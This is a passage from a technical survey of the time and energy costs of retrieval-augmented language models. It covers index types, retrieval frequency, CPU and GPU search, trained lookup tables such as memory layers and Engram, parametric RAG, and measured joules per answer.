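The 71 gigabytes come from storing 768 one-byte numbers per passage. The graph index stores the same compressed vectors plus about 1,000 bytes of links per passage, so links make up more than half of its size. For a billion passages, the graph index would need about 1.7 terabytes.

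The cluster index was faster for small batches and the graph index for large ones. Product quantization reduced the index to a third of its size but slowed the search, even though there was less data to scan. This is probably because the CPU has to look up and add a table value for every piece of every vector. *RAGO* describes Faiss, the search library that Shen and colleagues used, as limited by processor speed for this kind of index.

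Shen and colleagues then connected the search to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A6000 Ada GPU. The system added the best two passages to each 512-token prompt. With 32 requests in a batch, retrieval raised the time to the first token from 495 to 965 milliseconds. The extra 470 milliseconds went into encoding the query, searching, and reading the passages. The paper gives the search's share of the total as about 35% in one place and 45–47% in another. The lower figure, about 340 milliseconds, fits its other timings better. The slowest 1% of searches took at least 50 to 60 milliseconds longer than the median.

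Throughput fell by a factor of up to 20 as the datastore grew from 1 million to 100 million passages, so search time grew more slowly than the datastore. In *Hermes*, Shen and colleagues found that search time grew almost in proportion to the datastore at larger sizes. With a cluster index, searching took 61% of the time to the first token for a datastore of 10 billion tokens and 94% for one of 100 billion.

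Operators can reduce the computation needed for search by accepting lower recall, and the answers may not get much worse. Liang and colleagues scored Llama 3.1's answers by word overlap with reference answers and found that about 80% recall did nearly as well as exact search. The measure is crude and the questions came from one collection, so a legal or medical service might need higher recall. *RAGO* notes that researchers have not agreed on the best level of recall.

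### What frequent searches add

When a system searches again while generating an answer, the new passages usually replace the old ones at the front of the prompt. The model then can't reuse its KV cache, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. It has to process the new passages, the question and the answer so far from the beginning.

With a retrieval stride of $s$ tokens, each search and each re-reading serves $s$ written tokens. The energy per written token is therefore

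$$E_{\text{token}} = E_{\text{write}} + \frac{E_{\text{search}} + E_{\text{read}}}{s}$$

The same formula applies to time if the steps run one after another. Doubling the stride halves the added energy or time. $E_{\text{read}}$ grows as the answer gets longer, because each re-reading includes everything written so far. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the average re-reading covers the passages, the question and $(n-s)/2$ tokens of the answer.

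In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested a stride of 4, searching every 4 tokens, or 32 times per 128-token answer. After each search, the model reads 200 tokens of passages, 512 of the original prompt and on average 62 of the answer so far. It therefore reads about 24,800 tokens to write 128, compared with 712 if it searches once. A batch of 32 answers took nearly 30 seconds. Searching took 36% of that time and the additional reading 45%, or about 0.34 and 0.42 seconds per batched search. A faster index would therefore reduce less than half of this combined search and reading time.

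The timings in *Hermes* can be used to check the formula. With 100 billion tokens in the datastore, a batch took 32.0 seconds at a stride of 64 and 388.5 seconds at a stride of 4. If the answers had 256 tokens, as in the paper's other tests, these strides required 4 and 64 searches. Each search then took about 5.9 seconds, and about 8 seconds of the total didn't depend on the stride. For a stride of 16, the formula predicts 103 seconds, and the paper reports 101.8.

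Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) make the case for short strides in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. Their method, In-Context RALM, puts one retrieved passage in front of the text and leaves the model unchanged. The query is the end of the text, and the best version uses the last 32 tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell steadily as searches became more frequent. Ram and colleagues attribute this to relevance, since a query made just before a token is more relevant to it than one made many tokens earlier. For example, a biography may start with a birthplace and reach a court case a few sentences later, where a passage about the birthplace is little help.

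"In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models" uses a stride of 4 tokens as a compromise between perplexity and running time. RETRO, an earlier design, searched every 64 tokens. The paper also reports that BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, gave lower perplexity than three retrievers based on embeddings. BM25 also takes less computation because it needs no encoder.

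Retrieval with a stride of 4 lowered the perplexity of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 from 26.3 to 21.5, slightly better than the 22.0 of the 762-million-parameter version without retrieval. But the smaller model would need much more computation to generate text this way. If it reprocesses 500 tokens every 4 tokens, it processes 126 tokens for each one it generates. By the 2N rule, that takes about 87 billion FLOPs per generated token, against 1.5 billion for the larger model. The difference in time and energy would be smaller because GPUs process input much more efficiently than they generate output, but that efficiency would have to offset a 57-fold difference in computation.

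The gains from retrieval were also smaller in stronger models. Perplexity fell from 9.9 to 8.8 in LLaMA-7B but only from 6.3 to 6.1 in LLaMA-33B. Retrieval helped much more with factual questions, raising LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions from 12.0% to 31.0%. That test put two passages in the prompt at the start, so it is evidence for retrieval in general but not for searching every few tokens.

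### Guessing the result of a search

Frequent searches cause delays by leaving the GPU idle. *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Serving with Speculation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reduces these delays with a method called RaLMSpec, which works because successive searches made while generating one answer often return the same passages.

RaLMSpec keeps the passages it has already retrieved for a request in a small cache. At each lookup it searches only the cache, which takes almost no time, and the model continues writing with the passage it finds. After a few lookups, the system sends all the queries to the full datastore in one batch to check the cached passages. If any were wrong, it deletes everything written since the first wrong one and rewrites it with the correct passage. The final text is the same as with ordinary retrieval.

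The system eventually checks every query, so the number of full searches doesn't fall. It saves time by running the searches together. In exact search, the processor can fetch each stored vector once and compare it with several queries, so a batch probably saves energy too. With an approximate index, the queries may need different parts of the data, so they can share fewer fetches.

The extra work comes from generating text that the model then discards. Suppose the system makes three guesses at a time and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, the model generates 3.78 stretches of text per round, including any rewritten one, but keeps 1.96, so it does nearly twice the necessary work. If 90% of guesses are right, it does about 21% more work than necessary.

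Zhang and colleagues tested three models of up to 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A10 GPU, with a stride of 4. When the system always made three guesses and the index was approximate, it ran at only about 0.6 times the normal speed. The searches were already short, so the deleted text took more time than the batching saved. A scheduler fixed this by adjusting the number of guesses, $g$, to maximise the expected number of confirmed lookups per second:

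$$\frac{1-\gamma^g}{(1-\gamma)(ga+b)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that a guess is right, $a$ is the time for one guess and the writing that follows, and $b$ is the time for a batched check. When $b$ is small, it is best to make one guess at a time. With the scheduler and two smaller improvements, RaLMSpec was 1.75 to 2.39 times as fast as the ordinary system with exact search, 1.31 to 1.77 times as fast with BM25, and 1.04 to 1.39 times as fast with an approximate index. A 4% gain in speed could easily come with higher energy use, because the GPU spends less time waiting and more time writing text that the system then deletes.

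*PipeRAG* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) lets the model keep writing while the next search runs. The search has to start early, so its query is slightly out of date. Overlapping the two steps, or pipelining, hides the full search time only if writing takes at least as long as the search. In *Hermes*, pipelining cut the total time by a factor of up to 1.62, but the advantage shrank for larger datastores because the GPU finished long before the search did. Pipelining does not change the amount of work in each search.

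### Searching on CPUs and GPUs

*TELERAG* (Lin, Kamahori and colleagues, 2025) compared CPU and GPU search within whole RAG systems, using a 61-gigabyte cluster index of Wikipedia and Llama-3-8B on an NVIDIA H100. Averaged over six RAG designs, CPU search took 41% of the total time for single questions and 61% for batches of four. Moving the search to the GPU made the search 5.96 times as fast and the whole system 1.5 times as fast for single questions. For batches of four, the search was 3.87 times as fast and the whole system 1.8 times as fast.

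The energy saving is probably smaller than the time saving. If the H100 drew 700 watts during the search and the CPU drew 200, the GPU search would use about 40% less energy for single questions and 10% less for batches of four. This is a rough estimate, and the saving would be larger if it included the power that the GPU draws while it waits for a CPU search.

The index and the model together need 77 gigabytes of GPU memory, which just fits on an 80-gigabyte H100 but leaves almost no room for the KV cache. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the index in main memory and copying the relevant clusters to a smaller GPU, an RTX 4090, for each search. Scanning 256 of 4,096 clusters means copying about 3.8 gigabytes, which takes 0.12 seconds over a 32-gigabyte-per-second connection. The copying cancelled the gain from searching on the GPU, and the system was about 3% slower than with CPU search.

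TeleRAG starts copying clusters to the GPU before the query is final. In many RAG designs, a language model first rewrites the user's question. The original and rewritten questions usually point to similar clusters, so TeleRAG copies the clusters closest to the original while the model is still rewriting. It correctly predicted between 62% and 100% of the clusters needed, depending on the design and the questions. The CPU searches the rest. On the RTX 4090, this made the system 1.53 times as fast on average as with CPU search. TeleRAG also copies some data that no search uses, so part of the speedup may require extra energy.

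The largest datastores don't fit on a GPU. *RAGO* simulates one with 64 billion passages, each compressed to a 96-byte vector, which fills 5.6 tebibytes and needs at least 16 servers. Even if a search scans only 0.1% of the vectors, it reads 6.1 gigabytes. One CPU core would take a third of a second to scan that much at the 18 gigabytes per second the researchers measured, though many cores can share the work.

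In these simulations, searching took a much smaller share of the time when prompts and answers were longer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 86% for prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, and 31% for 2,048-token prompts and 512-token answers. Faster AI chips raised the share by up to 25%, because they speed up the model but not the search, which runs on CPUs. For questions about a single long document, with at most 100,000 passages, even exact search took no more than 0.4% of the time.

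### Joules per search

In *Hermes*, Shen and colleagues used RAPL to measure the energy of searches on a 32-core Intel Xeon Gold CPU. With a datastore of synthetic vectors representing 100 billion tokens, the CPU handled 5.69 searches per second. The paper reports 1,124 joules per query, but at that speed the CPU would have to draw about 6,400 watts. The figure probably covers a batch of 32 queries, which would mean about 35 joules per search and a realistic power draw of 200 watts.

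Gemma 2 used 2.2 joules to read a 512-token prompt on an A6000 Ada GPU. Searching the 100-billion-token datastore took about 16 times as much energy. Search energy grew nearly in proportion to the size of the datastore, so searching 10 billion tokens should take about 3.5 joules, not much more than reading the prompt. These figures cover the processors and leave out most of the rest of the server.

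The difference grows with the number of searches. A 256-token answer with a stride of 16 tokens needs 16 searches, which use about 560 joules with the larger datastore. Based on the paper's GPU figures, reading and writing use about 4.4 joules per stride, or 70 joules for the whole answer.

At their top speeds, the three indexes in the 2024 tests would use roughly 0.9 joules per search for the graph, 2.0 for the clusters and 2.6 for the clusters with product quantization, assuming the 32 cores were on two chips rated at 150 watts each. Exact search uses far more energy. Liang and colleagues measured 0.92 exact searches per second with 384-number vectors under full load. At about 300 watts for the CPU and memory, that is more than 300 joules per search.

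The Hermes system saves energy by searching less of the datastore. It divides the passages by topic among ten machines. A quick search on each machine finds one sample passage, and a thorough search then runs only on the three machines with the best samples. This gave results as good as searching all ten and cut energy use by a factor of 1.77. Slowing down the CPUs with less work to do saved another 10.1–14.5%. Slowing the searches further, until they took as long as the language model's work, raised this saving to about 20%.

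Shen and colleagues estimate from measurements on individual machines that, for a datastore of a trillion tokens, Hermes would make the whole system 9.33 times as fast as one with a single large index and cut its energy use by a factor of 2.10. The energy saving is much smaller than the gain in speed because several machines work at once, and each draws power. The saving fell from a factor of 2.20 with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to 1.87 with a 30-billion-parameter one, which itself uses a larger share of the total energy.

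New hardware could reduce the energy further, mainly by moving less data. *pHNSW* (2026) analysed a custom chip design for graph search and attributed 82–87% of the energy to memory access when using ordinary DDR4 memory. Filtering candidates with shortened vectors cut the energy per search by up to 57%. *REIS* (2025) moves the search into the storage drive, so most of the data stays there. On average, retrieval was 13 times as fast and 55 times as energy-efficient as on a high-end server.

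*Exact Nearest-Neighbor Search on Energy-Efficient FPGA Devices* (Dazzi, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2025) found that exact search used up to 11.9 times less energy on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, than on a multi-core CPU. *HADES* (2026) measured simpler searches on three small computer boards and found that each board drew nearly constant power, so the energy per search was roughly proportional to the time it took. On any machine with such steady power, a faster search saves energy in the same proportion. Time is not a reliable guide to energy when comparing machines that draw different power, or when a system becomes faster by using more machines.

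### The power drawn by an idle index

An index held in memory draws power even when idle, because memory chips have to refresh their contents constantly. In *Athena*, Liang and colleagues used the manufacturer's power calculator to estimate memory power for a database that reads its vectors from disk and makes little use of main memory. Each 32-gigabyte module drew between 4.6 and 5.2 watts, or about 0.15 watts per gigabyte. Fully idle memory would draw somewhat less.

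At that rate, the 166-gigabyte graph index in the 2024 tests draws about 25 watts, the 71-gigabyte cluster index 11 watts and the 23-gigabyte compressed index 3.5 watts. An index for a trillion tokens needs nearly 10 terabytes even with clusters, and draws about 1.5 kilowatts. The servers' processors and fans draw additional power.

Holding the graph index takes 25 watts, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours per day. For a service with 1,000 searches a day, that is about 2,200 joules per search, while the search itself takes a few joules. At 100 searches per second, holding the index takes a quarter of a joule per search.

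The most efficient index therefore depends on traffic. By the estimates above, the graph index uses about 1.1 joules less per search than the cluster index, but its memory draws 14 watts more, so it uses less energy only above roughly 13 searches per second. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because a service with so few searches would run them in small batches, where the cluster index was faster.

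Keeping the index on disk avoids most of the constant power draw but makes searches slower. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the disk-based database took about a thousand times as long per search as the one that kept its index in memory, and its CPU still drew 95 watts under load.

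## Lookup tables and adapters trained into the model

Several designs still use a lookup, but the entries are trained parameters. Most still count as parametric models, but like retrieval-augmented models, they read only a tiny part of a large store for each token. Training can arrange the store so that finding an entry takes almost no computation, but the contents become harder to change or trace.

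### Memory layers

A memory layer replaces the feed-forward step in some of a model's layers. It holds N pairs of keys and values, like a kNN-LM's datastore, but its values are vectors instead of tokens, and training sets both the keys and the values. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, finds the k keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values.

Scoring every key would take too much computation. With a million keys of 1,024 numbers each, it would take about 2.1 billion FLOPs per token, nearly as many as running a whole model with 1.3 billion parameters. An approximate index would be faster, but the keys keep changing during training, so the software would have to keep rebuilding it.

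*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by splitting each key in two. The layer stores two lists of √N half-keys, and every pairing of a half-key $a_i$ from the first list with a half-key $b_j$ from the second counts as a full key. It also splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, so the score of a full key is

$$s(i,j) = q_1 \cdot a_i + q_2 \cdot b_j$$

For N = 1,048,576, each of the two lists has 1,024 half-keys. The layer scores all 2,048 and keeps the best k in each list. If k is 32, that leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairings. The layer adds the two half-key scores in each pairing and picks the 32 pairings with the highest totals. Scoring the half-keys takes about 2.1 million FLOPs, a thousandth of the number needed to score every full key.

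The search is still exact. If a half-key is not among the best k in its list, any full key that contains it scores lower than k full keys with the same other half, so that full key cannot be among the best k overall.

Five years later, Meta's researchers scaled up the method in *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024), training models with up to 128 billion memory parameters. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model without memory layers answered 7.8% of the Natural Questions set correctly. Adding a million memory values, shared by three layers, raised this to 13.7%. A mixture-of-experts model with similar computation and slightly more parameters scored 8.1%. With 64 million values, the score reached 20.8%, fairly close to the 25.1% of Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train.

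The gains were largest on factual questions. In a model with 8 billion parameters plus 64 billion memory parameters, the score on one of two coding tests fell from 44.2 to 42.2. Replacing more than about three feed-forward steps also made the models worse, so lookups cannot replace all the ordinary computation.

A memory layer does very little arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. The standard PyTorch routine moved less than 400 gigabytes per second on an H100. Berges and colleagues wrote their own routine, which reached 3 terabytes per second, close to the chip's limit of 3.35. They still expected production use to need substantial engineering, and they did not report energy use. At two bytes each, 128 billion parameters fill 256 gigabytes, which requires at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs.

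### Engram: the text gives the address

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the most recent tokens to calculate where in a table to look, so it needs no search (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters. It then takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and converts each sequence to a table row number with a fixed formula called a hash function. Unrelated phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two phrases rarely collide in all eight. The 16 rows together form one vector. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, scales this vector according to how well it fits the context, and the model adds the result to its own vector for the token.

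A memory layer can select its entries only after the layers before it have computed the query. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can compute them before the model starts processing those tokens. During prefill, it can compute the row numbers for the whole prompt at once, and during decode, it can compute the next ones as soon as the model has generated a token. It can then copy the rows from main memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory, while the GPU computes the first layer. Placing the lookup deeper in the model would leave more time for copying, but a single lookup improved predictions most when placed in the second layer.

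Cheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H800 GPU with a 100-billion-parameter table in main memory and 512 requests of 100 to 1,024 tokens. Throughput fell 1.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and 2.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, from 6,316 to 6,140.

They did not measure energy, so the figures here are a rough estimate. At two bytes per parameter, the table takes up 200 gigabytes of memory, which draws 30 watts at 0.15 watts per gigabyte. If the GPU draws 700 watts, the larger model uses 0.111 joules per token without the table and 0.119 with it, about 7% more. The table's share of the energy would be higher on a service with little traffic.

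To compare quality at equal computation, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion for each token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 72 selectable experts, and the other replaced 17 of those experts with a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
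| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Gains were smaller on factual recall than on reasoning, which is surprising for a lookup table. To explain this, the researchers argue that a model normally spends several early layers working out that tokens such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" name one person, and that a lookup does this immediately, freeing those layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model.

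Engram may also save training energy. After 82% of the training computation, the Engram model predicted long texts about as well as the fully trained model without Engram. But a table cannot replace the rest of the model. In smaller tests, predictions were best when the table had 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and worse when it had most of them.

### Engram in released models

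DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which includes Engram, on September 10. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion parameters in the main model and 196 billion in Engram. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Its attention, training data and many other features also differ from its predecessor's, so comparing the two models' scores does not isolate the effect of Engram.

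*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek's model and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar table. DeepSeek's table is 203 gigabytes, 40% of the model's files. Each token needs 24 rows in each of two layers, or about 13 kilobytes, while a kNN-LM lookup in the WikiText-103 datastore scans about 50 megabytes. Work on the table takes about 1% of the time for a prefill step.

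Setting every table row to zero cut DeepSeek's PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6 and Qwen's from 39.6 to 26.7. These drops are evidence that the models keep facts in their tables, but they overstate how much the tables add. In the January experiments, switching off the table left only 29% of the TriviaQA score, but a model trained without a table scored just two points below the intact model because it stored the facts elsewhere in its weights.

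The table's main drawback is the memory it takes up. On a server with eight GPUs, keeping it in GPU memory takes 23.6 gibibytes (GiB) per GPU and leaves a ninth as much room for the KV cache as keeping it in main memory. Chen and colleagues reduced the table's GPU memory use to 3.0 GiB per GPU by storing a one-bit version of each number there and fetching more detail from main memory only for lookups with a large gate. Throughput was 11–31% higher than with the full table in GPU memory, and the PopQA score was 0.2 to 1 point lower, depending on how much extra detail the system fetched.

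The largest gates usually belong to rare names. In two-token lookups, heavily used rows accounted for 32% of lookups but under 4% of the estimated effect of compression errors. In a kNN-LM, by contrast, the retrieved neighbours' predictions were worst for rare tokens.

Other successors try to make the storage cheaper. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) puts the table in memory that several servers share. According to Chen and colleagues, this is nearly as fast as using each server's own memory. They also describe TN-gram, which matches Engram's prediction quality with 20–27% fewer table parameters, and TF-Engram, which builds a table without training and keeps part of it on solid-state drives.

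### A small network in place of a datastore

A trained network can also replace an existing datastore. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to take each context vector stored in a kNN-LM datastore and predict the token that followed it. The kNN-LM's mixing formula then uses the network's prediction instead of the one based on retrieved neighbours.

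On WikiText-103, the plain model had a perplexity of 20.13, the kNN-LM 16.92 and the model with the network 18.68. The network achieved 45% of the kNN-LM's improvement with less than 4% of the storage. With a vocabulary of 33,000 tokens, it would need about 85 million FLOPs per token, compared with 60 million operations for a lookup. However, like the trained table of Xu and colleagues, it runs efficiently on a GPU. Training the network takes two passes through the datastore and no searches, unlike later designs that copy the neighbours' full predictions.

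The network does more than compress the datastore. In a test with invented villagers, the training sentences gave each parent's name with an irrelevant detail, such as a former employer, and the test sentences left the detail out. The network reduced perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, while the datastore reduced it only to 17.69. The network seems to have learned to ignore the detail, which a search for similar contexts does less well.

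### Parametric RAG: one adapter per document

Parametric RAG still searches for documents but doesn't put their text in the prompt. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turns each document into an adapter, a small set of weights that the system adds to the model's own.

To prepare a document, a language model rewrites it once and composes three questions with answers. Training on this material then produces two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each feed-forward weight table $W$ that the method changes. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the best $t$ documents, adds their adapters to the model and generates an answer from the question alone:

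$$W' = W + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_j B_j^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For Llama-3-8B, each document's adapter has 2.36 million parameters and takes up 4.72 megabytes, while a 100-token passage takes up about 400 bytes as text. Adapters for 100 million passages would fill 472 terabytes, compared with 71 gigabytes for a compressed cluster index. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for popular documents, since most documents get few or no requests.

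They estimate the preparation for a document of $|d|$ tokens as equivalent to processing 12$|d|$ tokens, with 3$|d|$ for writing the extra material and 9$|d|$ for training. Each question then saves reading $t|d|$ tokens of passages. For N documents and Q questions, the method saves computation when

$$Q \times t|d| > N \times 12|d|, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{Q}{N} > \frac{12}{t}$$

The paper's threshold of two questions for every document in the store is correct if six documents are retrieved per question. The experiments retrieved only three, which raises the threshold to four. The estimate also assumes that texts are short enough to ignore the part of attention computation that grows with length, and that loading adapters takes negligible time.

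The claim looks better when all tokens count equally than when energy is measured. Preparation involves writing about 2$|d|$ tokens, while the saving comes entirely from reading fewer tokens. In the H200 measurements, a written token used at least 35 times as much energy as a prompt token. At that ratio, preparation uses as much energy as reading about 80$|d|$ tokens, and with three documents the threshold rises to about 27 questions per document. This figure depends on the model and batch size.

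Parametric RAG was modestly faster than ordinary RAG on two sets of questions. Ordinary RAG took 3.03 and 2.82 seconds per answer, while parametric RAG took 2.34 and 2.07 seconds plus 0.32 for merging and loading adapters, so the total fell by 12% and 15%. Su and colleagues expect better engineering to shorten the loading. On a busy server, however, requests that retrieve different documents can no longer share one set of weights in a batch, because merging gives each a different set.

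The quality of the answers is also disputed. With Llama-3-8B, Parametric RAG raised the F1 score on HotpotQA from 22.8 to 35.6. But F1 measures word overlap and penalises long answers, and Parametric RAG tends to give short ones. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked whether each response contained the correct answer and found no consistent advantage over ordinary RAG. Using adapters and passages together gave the best results in both studies. However, the model still has to read the passages, and this combination took about 12% longer than ordinary RAG, including the time to load the adapters, so it never recovers the energy used to prepare them.

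Newer versions reduce the one-off work. DyP-RAG trains a network that produces an adapter from a document on demand, and PolyP-RAG uses a small set of shared adapters for the whole collection.

### Updating, deleting and citing

| Design | Adding or correcting a fact | Deleting a document's contents | Citing a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| External datastore | Add or replace entries | Remove its entries | Show the retrieved text |
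| Memory layer | Train further | No set of entries belongs to it | Not possible from the lookup |
| Engram | Train further | Other phrases share its rows | Not possible from the lookup |
| Network replacing a datastore | Train further | Retrain without the document | Not possible from the lookup |
| Parametric RAG | Train a new adapter | Delete its adapter | Name the document, but the model has not read its text |

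Training on one example changes only a few entries in a memory layer, and Berges and colleagues hope this will eventually let models learn continually and forget less. Engram's fixed addresses make it easy to find the rows for a given name, but changing those rows may affect unrelated phrases, and the rest of the model may also store the fact being edited.

Parametric RAG preserves the most control because each document has its own adapter. However, the adapters work only with the model they were trained for, so an operator who switches models has to train a new adapter for every document. A store of text passages and its index, by contrast, can stay as they are.

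## Reading retrieved passages once per question

When a RAG system searches a datastore of moderate size once per question, the search takes little energy. Most of the extra energy goes into processing the passages. This can multiply the energy needed to produce a short answer several times, but it makes much less difference for a long one.

### One question from start to finish

*RAGMark* includes timings for each step of a RAG system that answers questions with Llama-3-8B. The datastore held 9.2 million Wikipedia passages, averaging 215.5 words each, and the index took up part of the memory of two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The main GPU also ran the encoder and the language model. These are the times with ten passages per question:

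| Step | What the system does | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Computes the question's embedding | 7 |
| Search | Compares it with all 9.2 million passage embeddings | about 27 |
| Prefill | Processes the question and passages and produces the first token | 322 |
| Decode | Writes the rest of the answer | 204 |

Each question takes about 560 milliseconds in total, and encoding and search take only 6% of that time. The two GPUs used 194 joules per question. Encoding and search would have used 27 of those joules even if each GPU had drawn its full rated power of 400 watts during those steps.

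Prefill probably used the most energy. It took the longest, and GPUs tend to draw more power in prefill than in decode. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reports 684 watts in prefill and 293 in decode on an H100 handling one request at a time.

The balance changes with a much larger datastore, as in the Hermes tests, where searching took far more energy than reading the prompt.

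### A formula for the energy of one answer

Wilkins, Keshav and Mortier (2024), in *Offline Energy-Optimal LLM Serving*, proposed a simple formula for the energy a language model uses to answer a request:

$$E = aI + bO + cIO$$

Here $I$ is the number of input tokens and $O$ the number of output tokens. Reading one input token takes $a$ joules, and writing one output token takes $b$ joules plus $c$ joules for every input token. Wilkins and his co-authors estimated the three values separately for seven models on A100 GPUs, and the formula explained more than 96% of the variation in energy. They had switched off the KV cache, so the models reprocessed the whole text for every new token. Their values of $c$ are therefore too high for an ordinary server.

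Delavande and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula with the cache switched on, using Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. Converted to joules of GPU energy, their results are $a$ = 0.22, $b$ = 7.7 and $c$ = 0.0010, plus a negligible constant. The $c$ value may be a misprint, because the paper's timings and power readings imply about 0.0001.

With these values, a 100-token question and a 200-token answer take about 1,600 joules. Adding 1,000 tokens of passages takes another 240 to 420 joules, depending on which value of $c$ is right. This raises the energy by 15–27%, although it more than quadruples the number of arithmetic operations. With a 20-token answer, the passages more than double the energy, from about 180 joules to about 400.

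The figures in joules are high because the model handled one request at a time and stored each weight in four bytes instead of the usual two. The formula is more useful for seeing what retrieval adds. If the passages contain $P$ tokens, the extra energy is

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{search}} + P(a + cO)$$

where $E_{\text{search}}$ includes encoding the question. The cost of writing, $bO$, cancels out as long as the passages don't change the length of the answer.

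The values of $a$ and $b$ vary greatly between systems. In the H100 tests, writing a token took 35 times as much energy as reading one. *The Cost of Context* (2026) puts the ratio at 750 to 850 with vLLM, an efficient program for running language models on servers, and at about 150 to 230 with less optimised software. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* points out that energy per token depends on more than the model. Prompt length, batching, cache reuse and hardware also affect it, so operators need to estimate the values on their own systems.

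### Why longer prompts make each written token more expensive

The model rereads the KV cache every time it writes a token, and each retrieved token makes the cache larger. When the model writes token number $t$, the cache holds $I + t - 1$ tokens. Adding this up over the whole answer gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{O} (I + t - 1) = IO + \frac{O(O-1)}{2}$$

The energy formula needs the term $cIO$ to account for the product $IO$. The other part, which comes from rereading the answer itself, is small when the answer is much shorter than the prompt.

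Rereading the passages matters more when the server batches requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token adds about 131 kilobytes to the cache, so ten passages of the size used in *RAGMark* add roughly 370 megabytes. A server handling one request at a time also has to fetch 16 gigabytes of weights for each token it writes, so the passages add only about 2% to the data it moves. In a batch of 32, the requests share the weights, or 0.5 gigabytes each, but every request has its own cache, so the passages add more than 70% to the data moved per request.

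*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia et al., 2026) studies GPU energy on a heavily loaded H100, with up to 1,024 requests in a batch. For Llama-3.1-8B with 512 tokens in and 512 out, its fitted model attributes 38% of the energy to rereading the cache and 26% to prefill. Rereading takes less energy when several attention heads share the same stored keys and values, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Without this sharing, a model of the same size would use roughly twice as much energy per written token in this example.

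The effect also varied in *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026), which tested ten models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. More energy-intensive prefill raised the energy per generated token by only 1.3% in one model but by 51.8% in another. Three of the models kept generating text after they had finished the task. Stopping them early on coding tasks saved 44–89% of the energy without making the code less accurate. If a RAG system's model does the same, shortening its answers could save more energy than retrieving fewer passages.

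The simple formula becomes less accurate for very long prompts because attention computation grows with the square of prompt length. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, added a term for $I^2$ after testing prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. They used Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters, on two H200 GPUs.

In their results, the squared term equals the linear reading term at about 35,000 tokens. For a 100,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it accounts for nearly half of the 2.1 watt-hours of GPU energy. The energy per written token rises from 2.4 joules after a 10,000-token prompt to 8.2 joules after a 200,000-token prompt. The squared term should matter little for a few thousand tokens of passages, so the simple formula is a reasonable guide there. However, the formula's average error was about 20%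 when Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted it separately to each of 13 models.

### Energy with zero, five and ten passages

*RAGMark* gives direct measurements of how much energy retrieval adds. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Passages | Main GPU (J) | Both GPUs (J) | Time to first token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 41 | 64 |
| 5 | 87 | 109 | 185 |
| 10 | 158 | 194 | 322 |

One sentence in the paper gives 87 joules as the figure without passages, but the results table and the paper's other calculations show that this is the figure for five passages.

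With ten passages, the two GPUs together used 4.7 times as much energy as without retrieval. This ratio slightly understates the increase because the total without retrieval includes 11 joules from the second GPU, which was idle and held no index. A system without retrieval would need only the main GPU, which used 30 joules, so the increase would be 6.5-fold.

The second GPU was nearly idle in the retrieval runs too. It drew about 65 watts on average and used 36 joules per question, mostly while idle. It may not have been needed, because an approximate index on the CPU took only about 1.1 milliseconds per search in a separate test.

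Smaller models showed a smaller relative increase. With ten passages, the energy used by both GPUs rose from 15 to 37 joules for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 34 to 98 for one with 3 billion.

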